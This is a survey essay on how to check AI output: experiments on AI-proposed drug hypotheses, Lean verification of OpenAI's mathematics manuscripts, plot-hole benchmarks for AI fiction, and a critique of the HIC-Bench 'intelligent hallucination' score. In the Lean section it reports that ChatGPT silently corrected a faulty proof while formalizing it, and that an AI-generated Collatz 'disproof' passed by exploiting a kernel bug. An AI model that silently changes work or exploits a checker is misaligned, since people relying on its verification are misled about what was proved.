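An experiment can test an idea that no published paper mentions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization, reported using its AI system Robin to search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris. It then listed drugs that might do this, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs.

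People tested highly ranked drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin used the results to propose more drugs. One drug from the later round, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, increased the cells' uptake of particles. That result supports the proposed mechanism in cells, but finding out whether the drug helps patients would take clinical trials.

Laboratories can't test everything a model suggests, so they have to select which ideas to try. A success among the selected ideas therefore doesn't show how good the model's ideas are on average. If a system produces 1,000 ideas, its developers test the 10 ranked highest, and 3 of them work, the success rate is 30% for those 10 and unknown for the other 990. Testing a few randomly chosen ideas as well would show whether the ranking had helped.

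A positive result is also more trustworthy when the system chooses its hypotheses well. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. If only 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, it will confirm about 40 true ones and 48 false ones, so more than half of the confirmed hypotheses will be wrong. If 500 are true, it will confirm about 400 true ones and 25 false ones. A positive laboratory result is therefore strong evidence for a well-chosen hypothesis, but a surprising result from a long list of guesses needs repeating.

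### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematical proofs can be checked more definitely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are far too many steps for a person. Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, is a programming language in which people or AI models write the theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows.

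On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, and that the changes included repairing proofs and correcting statements.

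A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because the kernel would have rejected the broken step. One day isn't long enough to check all of the roughly 400 papers without code, so the three withdrawals among them don't show that the error rate is under 1%. According to the collection's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

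**The right statement.** When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem written in the code is true. A reader still has to confirm that it is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3, \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

This statement is false, though the error is easy to miss. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so no valid proof exists. A mistake that made the theorem trivially true would be more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no such number would exist, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

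Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main result. According to Xena, there is no particular reason to expect the remaining tests to fail, but nobody has yet run them systematically.

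An expert can usually compare a formal statement with the intended one easily, but some statements depend on a great deal of other code. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena reports no known case of anyone carefully checking all of the most difficult definitions. The best evidence it gives that they are right is that the proof works, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

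Lean can confirm a theorem even if the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, with a faulty proof. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x = 0$, where the original expression is 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the written proof would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

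Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The paper and the code both bound the solution $N^{-1}F$ of a simpler equation in terms of a given function $F$:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{code: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest absolute value of $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The paper's bound is stronger because it needs four extra derivatives of $F$ instead of five. The code still proves the main theorem, so this difference isn't a reason to doubt the theorem. But a mathematician who wanted to use the stronger bound elsewhere would have to check the paper's argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the argument is wrong.

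Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text into code. Experts can still compare a single paper with its code, as the team did.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can contain bugs. In July 2026 somebody used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the code exploited an error in the kernel. The code also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug.

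Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the formal report. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, and users could recheck a proof with all of them, so an error would have to go undetected by several different programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of these kernels, which has its own proof of consistency, can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. For most AI-written mathematics, a mismatch between the paper and the code is a more realistic worry than a faulty kernel.

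The proof checker Lean applies the same standard to a proof that $2 + 2 = 4$ as to a proof of a famous conjecture. It can't determine whether a theorem is new or important, or whether a paper's introduction describes earlier work fairly. Those claims need citation checks and expert judgement, as they do in any other scientific text.

### Cost, delay and coverage

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales reports that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. Running such a large proof can still require a powerful machine. Xena reports running out of memory on an ordinary machine and needing one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

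The main practical differences between the checks are as follows. Where no measured cost or delay is available, the entries are rough estimates.

| Check | Reference | Cost | Delay | Share of the text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited work exists | Publication databases | Low, plus reading doubtful entries | Minutes to days | The reference list |
| It supports the statement | The cited work | Moderate, since somebody or a model must read it | Minutes to hours per citation | Statements with citations |
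| It is right | Other studies, retraction notices, new experiments | Low for retractions, otherwise high | Minutes to years | Statements with citations, though often only the important ones |
| Later papers agree with the hypothesis | Findings after a cut-off date | Low once the benchmark exists | None for past dates, years for new ideas | Hypotheses that somebody tested and published |
| An experiment confirms the hypothesis | The experiment's result | High | Weeks to years | The few hypotheses selected for testing |
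| A computer accepts the proof | The formal statement and the rules of logic | Formerly years of work, now mostly computing and expert review of the statement | Seconds to recheck small proofs, days or more to formalize large ones | The formalized theorems, but not the prose around them |

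## Consistency within a fictional world

Papers, experiments and proofs are little help in checking a novel, because most of what it describes never happened. A novelist can still make mistakes, such as making Clara an only child in chapter 1 and giving her a brother in chapter 6. Readers judge such details against the world of the story, but the author wrote down only a small part of that world, so readers have to work out the rest.

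### What is true in a story

Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but it is surely true in the stories that Holmes has one. In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis explained such truths using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Among the worlds where somebody tells the Holmes stories as known fact, he considers those that differ least from our own. Whatever is true in all of these worlds is true in the stories. Holmes has a liver in all of them, because people do, but its size varies, so no particular size is true in the stories.

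Some facts are true in a fictional world even though the text never states them, and a new story that contradicts them contains an error. Even if Doyle never wrote that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, a story in which Holmes strolls round the corner from Baker Street to Waterloo would contain a mistake.

The main objection to Lewis's account is that it doesn't give a reliable rule for filling in what the author left out. The entry on fiction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that staying as close as possible to the real world makes too many real-world facts true in the story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then that is true in the Holmes stories too. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes works out that a snake killed the victim by climbing down a bell-rope. If no real snake of that species can climb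 a rope, the rule implies that Holmes got the case wrong, but in the story he is clearly right.

Lewis also offered a second version, which replaces the real world with the shared beliefs of the author's community. This makes Holmes's solution correct, but it also implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that doesn't raise the question. Neither version accounts for genre conventions. For example, the director of a traditional zombie film doesn't have to explain that zombies shuffle instead of running.

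In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Stacie Friend argues that readers start by assuming that everything true in reality is true in the story, unless the work excludes it. She cites an experiment in which people read about Tom, who steals money from a shop and later learns that his friend lost his job over it. They read the next sentence faster if it mentioned Tom's guilt than if it mentioned his pride, so they had already inferred that he felt guilty.

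This is a plausible account of where readers start, but it doesn't settle every case, and Friend doesn't think it should. Henry James meant *The Turn of the Screw* as a ghost story, but an influential reading treats the ghosts as the narrator's delusions. Two careful readers can therefore infer different worlds from the same text, and two hallucination detectors can differ in the same way.

### Four faults

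Suppose a user asks for a historical novel about Clara, a third-class passenger on the Titanic who sees ghosts. The first chapter explains that ghosts appear only after dark. The novel could then go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | Example | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the earlier text | Clara, an only child, acquires a brother | The chapters so far |
| Breaking a stated rule | A ghost appears at noon | The rule, applied to the new scene |
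| Departing from the user's premise | Clara travels in first class throughout | The prompt |
| Misstating the real world | The ship sinks in May | The historical record, if the genre promises accuracy |

A detector that has only the novel can find the errors about the brother and the noon ghost, but not the wrong class of ticket, because a novel that keeps Clara in first class throughout is consistent with itself. When a detector checks the novel against the prompt, it should count only contradictions as errors, since almost everything in a novel is something the user didn't mention.

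Stories contain few checkable claims about the real world, but some genres depend on them. Readers expect accurate history from Gore Vidal's *Lincoln* and accurate forensic science from Patricia Cornwell's Scarpetta novels. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes this as an understanding between author and readers that what is true in the fiction won't depart from what the author takes to be the truth. This understanding may cover only general matters, such as how people traveled, or it may also cover particular events and people. A made-up conversation between Lincoln and his wife would probably be acceptable in a novel, but a made-up crime by a living politician might not be.

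Accuracy matters here because readers learn from fiction. García-Carpintero discusses how audiences infer truths about the real world from historical novels and biographical films, and psychologists have found that readers often scrutinize facts less carefully in fiction than in nonfiction. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* concludes that fictional statements can mislead but can't be lies. The potential to mislead is enough reason for an evaluator to check them.

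### Planting plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, used Lewis's theory to define a continuity error, the kind of plot hole in which a story contradicts itself. Let $F$ be the set of statements that are true in the story. A statement $e$ is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false:

$$F \setminus \{e\} \Rightarrow \neg e$$

The full definition adds the reader's background beliefs. In *Citizen Kane*, reporters investigate Kane's last word, although he apparently died alone. The film contradicts itself only if we assume that nobody hears a man who dies alone.

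The definition doesn't determine which of two conflicting statements is the mistake. Doyle puts Dr. Watson's only war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Each statement rules out the other, so both count as errors under it.

To get stories with known errors, Ahuja and colleagues altered existing ones, mostly with GPT-4o:

1. They divided a story into three acts and listed facts from the first act.
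2. They rewrote the story with one of those facts reversed.
3. They joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. They filtered the results automatically, then had at least three people check each remaining error.

In one Irish tale, some girls leave the house and the narrator never sees them again. In the altered version, the girls are still in the house when two men carry in a corpse.

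The checkers accepted about 70% of the altered stories. The benchmark combines 207 of these with 207 unaltered stories, averaging about 730 words. A second set contains 200 fairy tales averaging 2,700 words. A detector has to decide whether a story contains an error and, for a stricter score, also identify the conflicting sentences.

| Detector | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: strict score | Longer stories: accuracy | Longer stories: strict score |
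|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Entailment model | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Nine English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

The entailment model flagged every altered short story, but only because it flagged nearly every story, including about 94% of the unaltered ones. It compares sentences two at a time, without the events between them, so it can treat "The door was locked" and "The door stood open" as a contradiction even when somebody unlocked the door in between.

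On the short stories, the students and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Claude caught 83% of the altered stories and the students caught 64%, but the students raised fewer false alarms. The students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details. The models also misunderstood the stories, for example by treating a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale as an error. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

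Ahuja and colleagues then used Claude to check stories written by other models. It flagged 14% of the original short stories, but between 27% and 53% of modern retellings, depending on the model that wrote them. Summaries also had more errors than their originals, often because they omitted something. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A summary left out the brothers, so the dragon was still supposed to be asleep when he chased the prince.

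### Contradictions in longer stories

Most novels are far longer than these fairy tales. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues introduce ConStory-Bench, 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A model judge, o4-mini, checks each story for 19 types of error, such as wrong dates and forgotten abilities, and must quote both conflicting passages. Departing from the prompt is not one of the 19 types.

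The main score is error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{words}/10{,}000}$$

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 consistency errors per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's only 1,241. GPT-5 therefore made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, the lowest rate of all the systems tested, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. The most common errors involved factual details and timelines, which the writer of a long story has to remember for a long time. When a story contradicted itself about a date, the two passages were on average 30% of the story's length apart.

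Li and colleagues tested the judge on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). Their result is better evidence about hurried reading than about what careful editors can find, because they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. In the study by Ahuja and colleagues, students who had roughly 15 minutes for each story, all much shorter than these, matched the best model.

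The judge missed nearly half of the planted errors, so the densities are probably too low. They also depend heavily on the judge. DOME, a program that writes stories chapter by chapter, had a density of 1.0 in the study by Li and colleagues. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) ran DOME with newer models and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Counting errors the same way, they got densities of 6.9 and 9.6. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse at storytelling, so the new judge probably reports far more errors, and densities from different papers aren't comparable.

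Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly linearly with story length, although the correlation ranged from 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It is less clear whether the number of errors per word also grows. Each new sentence has to fit everything before it, and the number of sentence pairs that could conflict rises from 1,225 in a story of 50 sentences to about 12.5 million in one of 5,000. But *ConWriter* (2026) points out that a long story that remains coherent can have a low error rate, because its few errors are spread over many pages.

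Very long stories can also look better than they are because the judge stops listing errors. When Wan and Chen had a judge read whole stories by an early version of their system, the density of reported errors fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. A 100,000-word story therefore had only 1.8 times as many reported errors as a 20,000-word story.

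Their solution is to count only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking those words against everything before them. In a test with planted contradictions, the judge still found them just as well after 100,000 words of earlier text.

With this correction, density depends on how the writing program stores the story. Wan and Chen compared two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna. One rewrites a plot summary after every chapter. Their own method keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unfinished plot threads, and can look up earlier chapters. As the stories grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words, the density of contradictions rose from 6.7 to 9.4 with the summary, but only from 6.8 to 7.2 with the record. Even with the record, a 100,000-word novel would contain about 72 contradictions if its ending is typical of the rest.

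### Deliberate contradictions

A contradiction detector treats every sentence as a true report from one reliable source. Writers often break this assumption on purpose. Suppose a narrator insists that she never drinks, then describes finishing her third gin. The detector will flag a contradiction, although the author wants readers to notice that she is lying or deceiving herself. Lewis gives the example of a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything. Within the song's story, his boasts are lies. A detector could handle such cases by recording who makes each statement, because "she claims that she never drinks" does not contradict her drinking gin.

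To judge magical realism, the detector has to know the genre, which the user may have named in the prompt. Ahuja and colleagues describe an error in modern retellings where a horse talks to its owner and nobody reacts. This is a fault in a realistic story, but characters in magical realism normally take magical events calmly.

Some stories are about a contradiction. In Graham Priest's "Sylvan's Box", the characters find a box that is both empty and not empty. Lewis suggested dividing an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and accepting whatever is true in at least one of them. This works well for Watson, because we can accept that he has a wound in his shoulder and that he has one in his leg without accepting that he has both. But it suits "Sylvan's Box" badly, because every consistent fragment leaves out the contradiction the story is about.

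The difference suggests a test in which the reader removes one of the conflicting statements and sees what else has to change. The Holmes stories are almost the same without the leg wound, and adding a nurse at the bedside would fix the inconsistency in *Citizen Kane*. Priest's story depends on its contradiction, so making the box simply empty would remove the plot.

A twist can make an earlier sentence false. Suppose we read in chapter 1 that Clara's brother drowned in 1909, but in chapter 20 he steps off a train, having faked his death. Li and colleagues treat earlier text as the truth, so their method would count his return as the error. They admit that it can't tell surprise endings from mistakes. A twist, unlike a mistake, comes with an explanation of why the earlier sentence seemed true, which here is the faked death.

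Sometimes the text shows that a contradiction is intended. *Lost in Stories* includes, among its example errors, a scene in which a very shy student stands up and boasts to the whole class. The story's next sentence describes her classmates' surprise. This may be clumsy writing, but the surprise suggests that the change in her behavior was deliberate.

An evaluator of an AI-written story can sometimes check its plan as well. Wan and Chen's program writes an outline before the first chapter and keeps a list of planted clues. If the brother is alive in the outline, his return is a twist. The plan isn't conclusive, since a writer can improvise a good twist or plan one that no reader understands. Neither benchmark measures how often detectors flag deliberate contradictions, or whether a plan or a genre label would help.

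A detector can also excuse too much. Anyone can defend any mistake by declaring the narrator unreliable, and some philosophers read impossible stories that way. A detector should accept the excuse only if something else in the text supports it, such as other lies by the same narrator.

### Consistent but worthless stories

A 10,000-word story about a woman looking out of a window could easily have an error density of zero. Li and colleagues also rank models by a second score, the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors, on which longer dull stories would do even better. This score stops a model from winning by ending its stories early, but it also rewards padding.

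Measured results also show that more consistent stories can score lower for writing quality. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, Wan and Chen compared 10,000-word stories written in one go with stories from StoryWriter, a program that divides the work among several AI agents. StoryWriter's stories had slightly fewer contradictions (7.7 per 10,000 words, against 8.0) but a clearly lower score for writing quality (8.4 out of 10, against 9.2). An AI judge gave the quality scores, so they don't show what readers would prefer. But readers have forgiven Doyle for more than a century for changing the location of Watson's wound between stories.

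## Usefulness as a criterion, and whether it can be separated from error

Usefulness is the value of a text for its purpose, judged apart from whether evidence supports every statement in it. A consistent story can still be dull, and an error-free research proposal can still be pointless. Few people would object to judging usefulness alongside accuracy. The disputed claim is that some hallucinations are useful, and that a test that counts them all as faults therefore penalizes some of a model's best ideas.

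### The argument for valuable hallucinations

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares hallucinations to Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes around the Sun, which people at first dismissed as an error, and to Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. The survey defines creativity as producing something both novel and useful. It suggests letting a model produce many ideas, including hallucinated ones, then selecting and refining the best.

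Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, offer a formal definition. Their argument has five steps:

1. Language models will always hallucinate to some extent.
2. Hallucinations include content that a model has made up, and such content isn't always impossible.
3. Some of it describes things that aren't real now but could become real.
4. Content of this kind can give people new ideas or new ways to solve a problem.
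5. Developers should therefore try to raise the share of hallucinations that are valuable, instead of trying to remove them all.

In their notation, $p$ is the set of propositions that are true now, and $q$ is the set that people could make true. Valuable hallucinations are the propositions in $q$ but not in $p$:

$$\neg p \cap q$$

One of their examples is drawings of a building that nobody has built. They expect most valuable hallucinations to be extrinsic, meaning that they add to the source rather than contradict it.

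When people rate a model's answers for training, Chen and Wang would have them rank an answer without hallucinations first, a valuable hallucination second and a worthless one last. This makes sense for questions with known answers, but for a request for new ideas, it would put a safe truism above an inspiring guess.

The definition is also far too broad to pick out what is valuable. A chair with eleven legs is realizable, and so is an invented reference, since somebody could still write a paper with that title. Chen and Wang leave the judgement of value to human feedback and admit that it is subjective.

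Chen and Wang's main example shows how difficult this judgement is. They asked a language model, ChatGLM, to explain "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, a term they had made up. The model answered that the letters typically stand for concentration, composition, cross-interaction and curvature, and described how such formulas predict the behavior of mixtures. They found no apparent theoretical errors in the explanation and call it a valuable hallucination, though they accept that it mostly renames existing ideas.

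But the answer includes an equation for NRTL, a real model of liquid mixtures, that isn't the NRTL equation. A student who read the answer would also falsely believe that CCCC formulas exist. The useful part of the answer, a list of four things to consider about a mixture, doesn't depend on that belief.

Chen and Wang also report that a better prompt raised the share of hallucinations judged valuable, but there is no sign that it produced more useful ideas. They asked the model Qwen2.5 450 questions, many of them designed to mislead. They asked each question plainly, then again with instructions for the model to describe its reasoning, state its confidence and cite relevant information. Hallucinated answers fell from 124 to 101, but the number judged valuable was 8 both times, or 1.8% of all answers. The valuable share of hallucinations rose from 6.45% to 7.92% only because there were fewer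 worthless ones.

### Conjectures offered as conjectures

The main reply is that a conjecture presented as one isn't a hallucination. The octopus proposal, to test whether each arm stores its own memories, doesn't meet Kim and colleagues' definition because the idea is neither stated confidently nor known to be wrong.

*From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025), which develops a logic for reasoning about hypotheses, describes a conjecture as a claim added to established facts to answer a question they leave open. Scholars who accept the same facts about a painting can still disagree about whether Leonardo painted it, and so about its date and price. On this view, an AI's drawings of an unbuilt building are a hallucination only if the AI presents the building as real.

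The historical examples don't rebut this reply, because neither involves a false statement that turned out to be useful. Copernicus gave arguments and calculations for his theory, and its central claim was right. Fleming saw a real mold killing bacteria.

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of "hallucinated" proteins, which neural networks designed and which proved stable in laboratory tests. The word is misleading here too, because a design for a new protein isn't a false claim about existing ones.

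Columbus is a better example for those who defend hallucinations. He sailed west partly because he thought the Earth was much smaller than it is. If he had known the true distance to Asia, he might never have left. So a false belief, held as fact, can lead to a discovery. But nobody could have known in advance that this error would be valuable, and an evaluator has to judge a text before knowing what its errors will lead to.

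Defenders can also point out that models often state their guesses as facts. In Chen and Wang's experiment, the correlation between the model's stated confidence and answer quality (correct, valuable hallucination or worthless hallucination) was 0.009, so its confidence was almost no help in judging an answer. Removing every unsupported statement from such a model's output will also remove some good guesses. This is a real loss, but it seems better to make models label their guesses than to excuse the false statements.

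*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) tested a system in which several AI agents turn speculation into scientific hypotheses by criticizing and filtering it. Asking a model directly was one of the weakest methods on most measures. But the full system didn't beat simple self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer, on every measure. The paper concludes that hallucinations are useful only when a system treats them as speculation and checks them, not when people accept them directly. This supports the reply more than the original argument, because a system that treats an idea as speculation no longer presents it as fact.

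*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) also compared 79 models using 13,280 blind human judgements, and found that annotators accepted unsupported content at nearly the same rate whatever kind it was. Acceptance isn't the same as value, but this is some evidence that fabrication isn't an especially good source of valuable hallucinations.

### How HIC-Bench works

Yang and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark, HIC-Bench, of 100 tasks in ten scientific fields. One task is to propose a way to reduce city traffic using quantum levitation, in which a superconductor floats above a magnet. Six models each answer every task ten times, in at most 70 tokens (about 50 words). Under the standard prompt, the idea must be novel, feasible, valuable and logically rigorous, and the model must avoid "unsupported speculation".

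Two model judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, score each answer from 1 to 5 on three scales, and the benchmark averages their scores:

- **Originality.** A score of 3 means a combination of existing ideas that isn't trivial, and 4 means a highly novel but plausible approach.
- **Feasibility.** A score of 1 means that the idea violates basic science, and 3 means that it could work under specific assumptions but would be hard to carry out.
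- **Value.** A score of 3 means clear advantages, and 4 means a significant improvement over current methods.

An answer counts as an intelligent hallucination if it scores at least 4 for originality, at least 4 for value and at least 3 for feasibility. It counts as a defective hallucination if the judges answer "yes" when asked whether it is a hallucination, which they should do if it contains false or made-up claims, contradicts established science, deviates from reality or fails to address the task. Yang and colleagues call the remaining answers, which are neither innovative nor wrong, "neutral noise".

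For the levitation task, one intelligent answer proposed building magnetic grids into roads so that cars with superconducting plates would hover above them. One defective answer recommended working with local governments on land use and environmental impact. That advice is reasonable but has nothing to do with levitation, so a defective hallucination can consist entirely of true statements.

### What the score rewards

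HIC-Bench combines the two shares into one score. If $IH$ is the share of intelligent answers and $DH$ is the share of defective ones, the score is

$$S = w_1 \times IH + w_2 \times (1 - DH - IH), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The second term is the share of neutral answers. Collecting the terms in $IH$ gives

$$S = w_2 + (w_1 - w_2)\,IH - w_2\,DH.$$

Yang and colleagues normally set $w_1$ to 0.6 and $w_2$ to 0.4, which gives

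$$S = 0.4 + 0.2\,IH - 0.4\,DH.$$

A model that wrote only neutral answers would score 40%, and one that wrote only intelligent answers would score 60%. DeepSeek-R1, with 52.6% intelligent and 1.2% defective answers, scores 0.4 + 0.1052 − 0.0048, or 50.04%, matching the published figure. Two additional intelligent answers offset one additional defective answer, which is a reasonable trade-off for brainstorming.

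For work that needs high accuracy, Yang and colleagues set $w_1$ to 0.1 and $w_2$ to 0.9. The score becomes

$$S = 0.9 - 0.8\,IH - 0.9\,DH,$$

which penalizes an intelligent answer almost as much as a defective one. Applying both versions to the published shares shows how much this matters:

| Model | Intelligent | Defective | Score with $w_1$ = 0.6 | Score with $w_1$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
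| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 3.2% | 41.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 1.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% | 1.7% | 40.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% | 5.0% | 38.6% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% | 8.7% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| Only neutral answers (invented) | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest share of defective answers of the six models but comes last on the score meant to measure accuracy. GPT-4o-mini comes first with about four times as many defective answers. DeepSeek-R1 scores 43 points below the 90% that a model giving only neutral answers would get, and its intelligent answers account for 42 of those points. Yang and colleagues instead attribute its low score to trouble "maintaining precision".

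This penalty could be defended as deliberate, since Yang and colleagues describe intelligent hallucinations as partly at odds with reality, and a doctor or an engineer might want fewer of them. That defense works only if intelligent answers contain more false statements than neutral ones, which HIC-Bench doesn't measure.

If the penalty isn't deliberate, changing the second term to $w_2 \times (1 - DH)$ would fix it. The score then becomes $w_2 + w_1\,IH - w_2\,DH$, which never falls when a neutral answer becomes an intelligent one. With $w_1 = 0.1$, DeepSeek-R1 would score 94.2% and GPT-4o-mini 85.8%.

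### Whether intelligent hallucinations are hallucinations

An answer must be original, valuable and feasible to be labeled an intelligent hallucination, but it doesn't have to contain anything false. A brilliant proposal with good evidence for every factual claim would qualify. So DeepSeek-R1's score of 52.6% means that the judges thought about half of its ideas were good, not that half were hallucinations.

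The published examples also suggest this. One intelligent answer begins "Adopt a hemispherical resonator gyroscope array", which is a recommendation and can't be true or false. According to the reviewer's note, the precision it aims for isn't fully realistic with current technology, which makes the proposal ambitious but not false.

The labels "hallucination" and "intelligent hallucination" can also overlap. Judges should mark an answer as a hallucination if it deviates from reality, but an intelligent hallucination is also supposed to deviate from reality to some extent. The published procedure applies the judges' "yes" and the three scores independently, so one answer could get both labels. The formula would then subtract that answer twice when calculating the share of neutral answers.

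The choice of judges is another weakness, because both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are also among the six models tested. Two others, GPT-4o-mini and the winner, DeepSeek-R1, come from the same companies. To reduce bias, Yang and colleagues used separate conversations for judging and averaged the two judges' scores. Neither step would remove a shared preference for a style of answer, although there is no direct evidence that the judges had one.

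Yang and colleagues did check the labels against human reviewers, using 600 answers to the tasks on artificial intelligence. They report the judges' precision and recall, counting the reviewers' labels as correct:

| Label | Reviewers' share | Judges' share | Reported precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 13.0% | 14.8% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Defective | 4.2% | 3.8% | 95.7% | 88.0% |

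The printed recall of 87.4% for intelligent answers doesn't match the other figures and may be a misprint. The reviewers labelled 13.0% of the answers intelligent, which is 78 answers, and the judges labelled 14.8%, which is 89. A precision of 85.4% means that 76 of the judges' 89 were correct, so they found 76 of the reviewers' 78, a recall of 97.4%. The same calculation agrees with the printed figures for defective answers, where 22 of the judges' 23 were correct and they found 22 of the reviewers' 25.

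If it is a misprint, the judges agreed with people even more closely than Yang and colleagues report. But the check covers only one of ten fields, and the paper lists the lack of a full comparison with expert assessments among its limitations. The check also can't settle what the "intelligent" label measures, because reviewers and judges can agree that an idea is original, valuable and feasible without showing that it contains an error or would work in a laboratory.

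HIC-Bench is therefore better described as a test of short scientific ideas, with a separate count of answers that are wrong or off topic. Such a test is useful, but it can't show that hallucinations are valuable, because an answer can count as a hallucination without containing one.

### Experiments on creativity and error

Even if errors have no value, it might be impossible to reduce them without also losing good ideas. Das and Srivastava's theorem links hallucination to going beyond the training data, but it contains no measure of usefulness, so it doesn't show whether a model could keep its good new ideas and lose its false ones.

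Results from HIC-Bench suggest that usefulness and error can move in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues relaxed the prompt to ask only for novelty and value, and no longer for feasibility or logical rigor, the share of intelligent answers rose and the share of defective ones fell in all six models. For GPT-4o, intelligent answers rose from 9.6% to 18.6%, and defective ones fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. Giving the model background knowledge from Wikipedia lowered both shares in every model tested, as did lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Because off-topic answers also count as defective, the drops in defective answers may have had little to do with factual accuracy.

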